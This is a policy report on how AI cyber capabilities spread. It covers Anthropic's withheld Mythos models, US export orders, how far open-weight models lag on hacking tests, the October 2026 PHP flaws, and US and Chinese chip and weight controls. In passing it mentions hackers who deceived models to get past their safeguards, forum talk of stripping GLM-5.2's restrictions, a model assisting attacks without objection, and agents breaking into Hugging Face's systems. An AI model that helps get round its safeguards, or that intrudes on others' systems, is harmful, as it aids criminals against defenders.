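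China rejected the advisory on 9 September. The Commerce Ministry called the accusation baseless and described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use. It accused the United States of a double standard, saying that American companies distil Chinese models too, according to the statement translated in National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry also said that security agencies were protecting the business interests of a few companies, and threatened countermeasures. A Foreign Ministry spokeswoman credited China's progress to its own "technological self-reliance", according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately answer AP's questions.

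The ministry is right that distillation is common. Anthropic calls it a legitimate method and says leading labs use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. The American complaint is about distillation without permission. DeepSeek published R1 under a licence that lets anyone train other models on its outputs, while Anthropic's terms forbid competitors to do this with Claude. That difference answers much of the charge of a double standard, but it doesn't settle whether breaking a company's terms of use is a matter for national security agencies.

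Anthropic argues that a model distilled from a leading one doesn't inherit its safeguards. The company says its own research found that such a model can help people achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, even when the training data contains little about either subject. The new model's developer would have to repeat the safety training, and may not bother. If the developer then publishes the weights, a criminal group can download them and remove any safeguards the model has.

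However, criminals don't have to wait for a copy. The same Anthropic report describes how suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment to keep it private, used Claude to speed up their thefts between December 2025 and August 2026. Non-state groups therefore began using such models at most 23 months after o1, and may well have begun earlier. Anthropic could close those accounts when it found them, which the publisher of an open-weight model can't do.

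A developer can also withhold its strongest model from the public. Anthropic offers neither Mythos 5 nor its predecessor, Mythos Preview, to the general public, and says it has seen no attempts to distil either model.

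## Claude Mythos: a cyber capability its developer held back

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the general public. It is a general-purpose language model, but it is unusually good at finding software flaws and writing programs to exploit them. Anthropic said that in a few weeks of use the model had found thousands of zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser.

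Anthropic gave access to a group of large companies and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It called the arrangement Project Glasswing. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Mythos #2* that Anthropic offered $100 million of free use and $4 million in donations, and promised to report on progress after 90 days.

The company expected other developers to have the same capability before long, including some who might not be careful with it. It warned that the effects on economies, public safety and national security "could be severe", in an announcement quoted by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). Project Glasswing was meant to let defenders find and fix as many flaws as they could before other developers caught up. The NSA, by contrast, had used the flaw behind EternalBlue for years before it told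 Microsoft.

Few outsiders could test Anthropic's claims, and the company had a commercial interest in making its product sound powerful. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Gary Marcus suspected the danger was smaller than it sounded. He quoted a friend in cybersecurity who complained that it was unclear how Anthropic had found the flaws and how much humans had helped.

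Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, soon supplied some outside evidence. An earlier Claude model, Opus 4.6, had already found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, according to Anthropic, and Mozilla rated 14 of them as high-severity. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that, after getting access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months. That is about 14 times the earlier monthly rate. Extra staff and attention may explain part of the increase, but Mozilla's decision to fix the bugs is evidence that they were real.

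### A second company within weeks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tried Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 computers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. In May a newer version did so in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10.

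Ten attempts are too few to rank the models. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance would still produce a gap this large more than a third of the time. The simulated network also had nobody watching for intruders, and attackers faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-defended company would be a harder target.

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI lasted weeks. Training a new model usually takes months, so OpenAI can hardly have copied Mythos Preview in that time. Both companies probably reached the capability by making their models better at programming and at long tasks generally. Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance* gives a similar explanation for GPT-5.5's results. In *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (Hendrix, 2026), Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, said that Mythos was probably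 the best model for finding bugs but was not "the unbeatable cyber God" it was reputed to be. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had overtaken the next version of Mythos, Mythos 5, on The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

### Eighteen days of export controls

The US government stepped in after Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a restricted version that shares its base with Mythos 5, on sale in the second week of June. Anthropic had trained Fable 5 to refuse offensive requests and had added a filter to block any that got through. On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Hendrix reports that Anthropic complied by switching both models off for every customer. The order did not cover Mythos Preview.

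The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) examined it. According to HEAL Security, the order rests on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule about products that might reach foreign military intelligence. The department had never used that section against a commercial AI model.

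Officials were worried about a possible way round Fable 5's safeguards, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Stamos organised an open letter from security experts, who argued that models like Mythos were good, but not uniquely good, at finding and exploiting flaws.

The department lifted its controls in two stages. A letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to listed organisations without a licence. Quartz (2026) reported that the list had roughly 100 organisations, including federal agencies. A second letter, dated 30 June, withdrew the remaining controls on both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos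 5* (2026). Anthropic had meanwhile promised to work with the government on standards and releases for the two models.

Under the ordinary rules, the government could not have classified Mythos 5, because Anthropic had built it with its own money. The government still took the model off the market with a letter. This worked only because customers reached the model through Anthropic's computers.

The order also applied to only one company. In the same month Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work at that time. CAISI also found it significantly weaker than the best closed American models, so Uren (2026) goes too far in arguing, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that such models had made the dispute irrelevant. Still, the order did nothing to slow Z.ai, and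 it took the strongest tools away from allied countries' defenders as well as from rivals.

### How far behind open-weight models are

AISI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the closed model that a new open-weight model roughly matches and counting the months between their releases. In July 2026 it put the lag in cyber capabilities at 4 to 7 months. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, it had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in internal tests.

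The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks. The easiest suit people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest usually need someone with more than ten years in the field. Each model gets five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

The simulated attacks give the higher figure. AISI ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished about level with Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

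The 4-to-7-month range describes only the best open-weight model. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the strongest closed models for cyber work, so V4-Pro's lag on that test was longer than seven months. However, AISI did not tune the open-weight models for its tests and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

The open-weight models were also much cheaper to run. The per-task costs below cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

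| Open-weight model | Closed model it matched on short tasks | Cost per task, open and closed | Cost of a 100-million-token attack run, open and closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $6.12 and $15.17 | $46 and $85 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | $0.28 and $12.50 | $1.19 and $85 |

AISI based these figures on the developers' advertised prices, and actual computing costs may differ. The last column gives the price of an attempt, however far the model got. V4-Pro's $1.19 would be good value only for an attacker who could use a partial result. The figures exclude the cost of developing the models, so they don't show how much Z.ai or DeepSeek saved by coming second.

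A more serious limitation is that AISI matched both open-weight models with closed ones released before Mythos Preview. AISI counts Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps since it began testing, and warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. A four-month lag behind Opus 4.6 therefore didn't guarantee that an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview by August.

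Epoch AI has since measured a newer model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, by another method. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 16 October 2026) used the Cyber ECI, a cyber version of the index Epoch AI uses to track general ability. GLM-5.3 scored highest among open-weight models, but the leading closed models had reached that score six to seven months earlier. In May, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* had put the lag in general ability at four months.

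A model that is excellent at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them may get the same index score as one that is fairly good at both. The two lag estimates overlap. They also use different tests and models, so they can't show whether the lag grew between July and October.

### Finding flaws and building attacks

An attacker who has found a flaw still needs a program that exploits it reliably, and open-weight models are further behind at writing such programs than at finding flaws. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports results from Z.ai's own tests. On CyberGym, which tests finding known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests building exploits, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 78.0%. In a third test, with a six-hour limit, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-building tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

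Z.ai had little reason to exaggerate Anthropic's advantage, so the gap in exploit-building is fairly credible. The near-tie on CyberGym is less informative. Three leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.6%, scored within a point of one another, so the test may no longer distinguish between them.

Other testers found a similar gap. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Moonshot's open-weight model significantly below the newest American ones. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 could not complete the hardest exploit-building levels, though it did better than GLM-5.2 and helped with attacks without objection. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* describes an October attempt to use AI models to adapt an exploit for the programming language PHP to a new target. Frontier models succeeded within hours, while the open-weight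 models tested all failed.

An experiment with Firefox weakens the objection. Mozilla publishes the code of some security fixes before the corrected browser reaches users. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 fixes of this kind in a controlled test that attacked nobody. The model produced working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each.

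Building an exploit from a patch is easier than starting with nothing, because the patch shows where the flaw was. But it used to require skilled reverse engineers, and Anthropic says a shortage of them limited this work. It reports that Mythos Preview built exploits for 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches on its own. The Firefox experiments with Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 counted different things, so they can't show how far behind GLM-5.3 is. They do show that an open-weight model can now do a job that once required a scarce specialist. A criminal would still have to get the exploit to victims and use the access it provided.

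### October 2026

Between 16 and 23 October 2026, five major security problems became public, and people in the industry began calling the month "Black October". The best known was a pair of flaws in PHP, which runs on about 70% of websites by one widely repeated estimate. An attacker could use them to take control of the computer behind a site.

According to Sundararajan's *Black October*, researchers had suspected since 2004 that such an attack might be possible, but nobody could make it work. The security company Calif built working exploits in early August 2026, using both OpenAI's models and human expertise. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* reports that OpenAI and Google-owned Wiz later found the flaws independently with AI tools. PHP's developers released a fix on 21 October.

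Technical details leaked before the fix was ready. Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October and does not know how the attacker learned of the flaws. The internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement and millions soon after. The British government took 32 services offline, mostly as a precaution.

Known successes were much rarer. On 24 October the PHP Foundation still hadn't heard of one. Two days later the security company Dream reported that attackers had taken over 24 firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Two belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Hacktron says successes were few because attackers have to adapt the exploit to each target. Attackers had more success with flaws in Plex, a program for streaming home video, and used them to install software that mines cryptocurrency. No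 one has confirmed any misuse of the compromised keys for website certificates, another of the five problems.

These disclosures were part of a wider increase. Large technology companies and open-source projects now report about 600 critical flaws in a typical month, up from a couple of dozen a few years ago, according to Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026), which cites an Epoch AI graph. But The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* cautions that successful attacks may not have risen at the same rate. Once defenders report and fix a flaw, attackers can no longer use it against people who install the fix.

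### Whether open-weight models caused harm

No open-weight model is known to have contributed to the October attacks. Calif and OpenAI used closed models to find the PHP flaws, and Wiz used in-house ones. Dream found signs of AI-assisted tools on the firewall attackers' computers but has no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit.

Evidence from other attacks is also thin. The Information reported, according to Mother Jones, that hackers used models from Anthropic, Moonshot and Elon Musk's SpaceX to automate much of a campaign against 400 financial institutions in Latin America. The hackers got past some safeguards by deceiving the models about what they were doing. Moonshot publishes its models' weights, but Anthropic doesn't, so the case doesn't show that the hackers needed an open-weight model.

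Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions an August report by Dream that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An agent is software that lets a model carry out a series of actions by itself. An open-source agent can run on a closed model, so it is unclear here too whether the attacker used an open model. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that users of Russian-language hacking forums have discussed how easy it is to remove GLM-5.2's restrictions, but this is evidence only of interest.

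Criminals were using AI before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates whom Anthropic caught using Claude had started four months earlier, in December 2025. No criminal group is publicly known to have used a model as strong as Mythos Preview.

A few weeks before Black October, Lambert had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos with open weights in April. He thought GLM-5.3 had reached the same level, and he could see little change more than a month after Z.ai published that model's weights. He wrote that people who had warned of disaster had made a testable prediction, and that the evidence was going against it. On 30 October he largely stood by this argument but admitted he was nervous about it. He was no longer sure that "fine" described a period in which the whole industry would have to change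 how it works with software, at great expense.

He is right that no harm on the scale of crippled infrastructure has followed, and such harm would be hard to miss. But GLM-5.3 is a doubtful substitute for Mythos. It is well behind Mythos 5 at building exploits. If Lee and Barry count back from its August launch, as AISI's method would, it is level with the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview.

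Z.ai published the weights after two weeks of testing with selected security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. By then defenders had been repairing software with Mythos Preview for nearly five months, so a quiet September is weak evidence about what would have happened if criminals had obtained Mythos in April. Smaller harms may also have gone unnoticed, because a criminal who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no record with its developer.

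### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She argues that governments should use that time to prepare, because stopping the spread permanently is unrealistic. AISI similarly describes the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones as "preparation time" for defenders who have the strongest closed models.

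The approach suits software fairly well because one patch can protect every computer that installs it. Firefox is the best example so far, since Mozilla made more than a year's worth of repairs in a month. The number of easily found bugs may also be limited. Jake Williams of the security firm Hunter Strategy told WIRED that there is "only so much of this low-hanging fruit", as The Vanguard USA reports. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, no longer believes that anyone will be able to fix all the bugs, according to UNN's *Cybersecurity experts sound the alarm over a new era of AI-powered hacking* (2026).

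Getting fixes onto computers takes longer than finding flaws, and the blogger jyn's *a year to fix security* calls it the hard part that remains. About eleven weeks passed between Calif's first PHP exploits and the official fix, which didn't cover older versions of the language. Volunteers did much of the work. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, complained that the process was slow and manual, and suggested that governments might have to repair other people's servers. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital needs longer.

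Fixes can also help attackers. If a model can turn a published fix into an exploit for $1,000, everyone who hasn't yet installed that fix is in more danger. For that flaw, the months of preparation shrink to the days or weeks between the fix's publication and its installation. Mozilla could reduce the risk by publishing fixes and updates together, but open-source projects normally work in public, and many can't control when their users update.

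Defenders also don't know how much time they will have. Z.ai chose to wait two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3's weights, and another developer might not wait at all. Governments can waste some of that time. The 18 days of export controls equal a twelfth to a seventh of AISI's 4-to-7-month lag, though defenders lost less than that because the order left other models available.

Another difficulty is that a small charity or a local water company was never likely to be among Anthropic's selected partners, and defenders outside that group may have to rely on the same open-weight models as the attackers. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Z.ai has also published a list of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including parts of Linux. Keeping such models from the public for longer would give well-connected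 defenders more time to prepare, but it would deprive others of their best tools.

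## Controls on AI chips and model weights

No government can recall published weights or easily contain a training method. But training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, each of which has to be manufactured. Since 2022 the United States has tried to slow China's progress in AI mainly by restricting its supply of these chips. In October 2026 China proposed its own export controls, which would cover model weights and chip designs.

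### Why chips are easier to control

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them. Two South Korean companies and one American company supply nearly all the high-speed memory the chips need.

The chip supply chain is probably narrowest at lithography, where a machine uses light to print a circuit's pattern onto silicon. Shorter wavelengths allow finer patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. They make this light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. The best older machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres. A factory can print finer patterns with them by exposing the same layer several times, but every extra step raises the cost and the chance of ruining the chip.

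The Dutch government has not let ASML sell EUV machines to China. Plans alone would not be enough to build one because, like a fighter engine, it depends on the skills of a few specialised suppliers. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype with the help of former ASML engineers. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip.

AI chips are harder to guard than enriched uranium, because companies buy millions of them for ordinary business and rent them out over the internet. Controlling chips also does little to stop a criminal group, which can download a trained model. The controls mainly affect governments and companies that want to train leading models themselves.

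### The first controls and the AI Diffusion Rule

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The rule covered only chips that both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as its best chips but exchanged data more slowly. DeepSeek reported training V3, the model it later turned into R1, on 2,048 H800s.

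BIS closed this gap a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which dropped the test of connection speed and relied mostly on a chip's total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, above the limit of 4,800. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with a TPP of about 2,400. In December 2024, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added high-speed memory to the controls and extended BIS's reach over foreign-made equipment.

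Chinese companies could still get chips through other countries. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for chip exports to most of the world (Mayer Brown, 2025). The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners could buy chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained cut off. Each country in between had a basic allowance of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, and companies that met security requirements could buy more.

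The rule also introduced the first American export control on model weights, which covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP. It exempted published weights, as well as closed models weaker than the best published one, since a rival could download something better. BIS described the aim as "responsible diffusion" of frontier AI.

Nvidia and several governments in the middle tier objected to the rule, and critics warned that those countries would turn to Chinese suppliers. In May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS formally withdrew the rule, including the tiers and the control on weights, on 16 November 2026, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote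 Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports. The United States has therefore never enforced a general export control on model weights. Its order against Mythos 5 covered only one company.

### The H200 and Beijing's refusal

The Trump administration also changed course on direct sales. In 2025 it first restricted the H20, then let Nvidia sell the chip to China in return for 15% of the revenue. That December, President Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's computing power.

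BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Officials had previously refused applications to sell such chips to China by default. They now consider each application on its merits if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory speed is within a set limit. The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay any American order, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. Shipments of a given chip to China can't exceed half of those to American customers. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remain banned, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

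Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had argued that keeping American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors. Both arguments depended on China being willing to buy the chips.

The United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but the Chinese government withheld permission for large-scale imports, so few of the chips had reached the mainland by the middle of 2026. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and around 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong, according to Reuters reports cited in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

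Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales to China of licensed H200-generation chips for the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2% of its revenue. Spread over 600,000 chips, that would be $4,000 each, far below the price of an H200, so the figure can't include most of the chips in Hong Kong. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped these shipments, but gave no reason. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) had already described Beijing's wish for tighter control over its own technology. In *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University says that China had largely refused deliveries before Nvidia's decision.

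### Smuggled and rented chips

CNAS researchers estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The range is wide because outsiders know little about this trade.

The best-known suspect is Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that US officials have investigated since 2024 for possibly diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. Huang resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of the company, according to *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ETV Bharat.

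Megaspeed also had a business that needed no smuggling, renting computing power in South-East Asian data centres to Chinese companies. American rules covered shipping chips but not using them over the internet, so a company in Beijing could lawfully train a model on chips in Malaysia that it wasn't allowed to import.

BIS moved to close this loophole on 16 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a company headquartered in China access to more than 12 million TPP. That equals about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running at 40% of their peak speed, 750 such chips would take about two years to perform 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the amount in the largest known Chinese training runs. The allowance is therefore enough for small projects but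 not for training a competitive model.

Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences now, unless the buyer is an American company that meets reporting requirements. In effect, BIS replaced the Diffusion Rule's worldwide tiers with a list of five countries and a rule about customers. The law firm Gibson Dunn correctly predicted in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) that the concerns behind the Diffusion Rule would continue to motivate Trump's officials, who took 22 months to issue a narrower replacement.

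The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion next year. Licensed sales to China were less than $10 billion a year. Some of the forecast loss would come from customers with no connection to China, and Nvidia expects other buyers to take the chips. Even so, the difference suggests that Chinese companies were getting much more computing power from rented chips than from licensed imports.

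### How much the controls achieved

As of 20 October 2026, no Chinese company was known to have released a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Epoch AI estimates cited by the newsletter ChinaTalk (2026). Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 25 times as much.

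Controls can't explain the whole gap, because the American companies also have far more money. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Since early 2026, Beijing has also caused part of the shortage. A cluster of 50,000 H200s, a twelfth of the number waiting in Hong Kong, could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months at 40% of its peak speed. Its owner would also need electricity and networking equipment, but several Chinese companies could probably provide both.

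Supporters of the controls can fairly claim that the controls preserved an American lead in compute, but the lead in what models can do is much smaller. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were about four months behind in May. Unless Chinese companies would otherwise have overtaken the Americans, the controls can't have added more than those few months to the lead. The controls may have mattered more after training, since a company with more chips can run more copies of a model and serve more customers, which tests of a single model don't measure.

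Critics reply that Chinese companies learned from the shortage to do more with less computing power. DeepSeek's memory-saving methods are consistent with this, as is the popularity in China of mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. But the H800s that DeepSeek used had the full calculating power of an H100, so V3 is a poor test of what a company can do without good chips. American developers also use mixture-of-experts designs, so these designs give Chinese companies little advantage over them.

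The effect on China's own chip industry may last longer. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone with an advanced processor that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made without EUV machines. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, a third of the number of H200s now in Hong Kong. Huawei has presumably increased production since. China was subsidising chipmakers long before 2022, but the controls gave those chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Beijing has since extended that protection from competition by refusing the H200, and the United States can't undo it by deciding to sell more.

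So far, the evidence that the controls limited China's compute is much stronger than the evidence that they limited its models. If the next few years of AI development matter most, the delay may have justified the controls. Over ten years, however, Chinese industry could stop needing American chips, and the United States would then have little left to withhold.

### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and its science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to a catalogue of those whose export is banned or requires a licence. The official announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), lists 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The draft would ban exports of six of the AI technologies and require licences for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

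One proposed ban covers technology that uses AI to write malicious code and alter it to escape detection. Tools that find software flaws would need a licence, because defenders use them too. Companies would also need a licence to export designs for AI chips at 14 nanometres or below. But a Chinese company that sends its designs to a foreign factory could get the licence automatically, which suggests that the industry still depends on such factories.

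For large models, the controlled "core technology" includes weights, source code, the design of the model and methods of training it. A model would qualify if it met any one of three thresholds:

| Threshold | Chinese models above it in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute | None known |
| At least two trillion parameters | Four, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max |
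| A place in the world's top ten | Unclear, but probably more than four |

The compute threshold is the same as the Diffusion Rule's. It would miss many strong Chinese models, because a mixture-of-experts model takes less compute to train than its size suggests. The parameter threshold catches more of them, though a developer could stay just below two trillion parameters. The top-ten threshold is the broadest and vaguest. It covers overall performance, special skills, usage, safety and training efficiency, and the draft doesn't name an organisation whose rankings would count. ChinaTalk points out that a high position on a single narrow measure might be enough to meet it.

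The exemptions are wide. Foreigners could keep using a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface, because its weights would stay with the Chinese company. Technology that is already public, through open weights or academic papers, would also be exempt. A company that wanted to publish new weights would need a licence, but MOFCOM says it would grant these automatically and almost at once. A company would need an ordinary licence to give a restricted model to a foreign customer to run on the customer's own computers.

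In ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), MOFCOM's spokesperson warned that "non-state actors or malicious entities" might obtain AI technology that writes malicious code and use it against infrastructure, defence or government systems. The warning was about that technology, not open-weight models in general. Much of the draft looks more like commercial protection. Ryan Etzcorn of Ankura China Advisors told Bloomberg that Beijing was targeting industries in which China has a growing edge. ChinaTalk adds that Xi Jinping has treated intellectual property as a matter of national security since at least 2020, so officials may see little difference between security and commercial motives.

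### What happened after the consultation

One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with MOFCOM before selling any of the 40 technologies abroad, licensing it to a foreign user or letting a foreign owner take control of it. This also applies to deals that were already under way. ChinaTalk found no such interim system in earlier revisions of the catalogue, and it links the ownership rule to Manus, a Chinese-founded AI company that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, and Chinese authorities later had the deal reversed.

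Registration doesn't require official approval, but it lets the government see what companies are exporting before deciding what to restrict. The form also covers exports made without a contract. According to ChinaTalk, this could include publishing weights, and companies have to judge for themselves whether it does.

The public consultation closed on 15 November. Two days later the state newspaper Global Times defended the proposal in *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) but announced no result. On 20 November the law firm Akin, in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), described the scope of both the controls and the registration requirement as unsettled. MOFCOM announced separate controls on some legged robots on 30 November, according to HK01's *商務部對腿式機械人實施出口管制* (2026), but appears not to have published a final version of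 the AI list by early December. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still called the changes a proposal in a note posted on 3 December.

The American rule on rented chips came out the day after the consultation closed, and it may affect the final list. On 17 November, MOFCOM threatened unspecified countermeasures if the United States went ahead, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. When Trump and Xi met on 19 November, both sides promised to cooperate more on AI, according to the Chinese account in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

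### If China published fewer weights

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, so a Chinese limit on publishing weights would affect the spread of AI to everyone else more than the contest with the United States. Suppose Z.ai trained a model as good at building exploits as Mythos, and Beijing refused to let it publish the weights. Z.ai and the Chinese government would still have the model, so the refusal would not lengthen the American lead over China. But a criminal gang abroad would have to steal the model, use it through an account that Z.ai could close, or wait for another developer to publish something similar. Small organisations that defend themselves with Chinese models would also have to wait.

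The draft would not have this effect as written, because it provides for automatic licences for open publication. But an automatic licence still requires an application, so officials would learn about a model before its release and could presumably stop granting licences automatically if a model worried them. American export rules don't give Washington this opportunity, because developers don't need a licence to publish weights.

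Publishing weights made sense for Chinese AI companies while they were behind. They gave up revenue and secrecy but gained users and trust that they could not have bought. As they catch up, they have more to lose by giving their work away, and their government has more reason to worry about who receives it. But the companies still compete with one another, and one that stops publishing may lose its foreign users to one that continues. Beijing also wants developing countries to adopt Chinese AI, and free weights are one of the best ways to persuade them.

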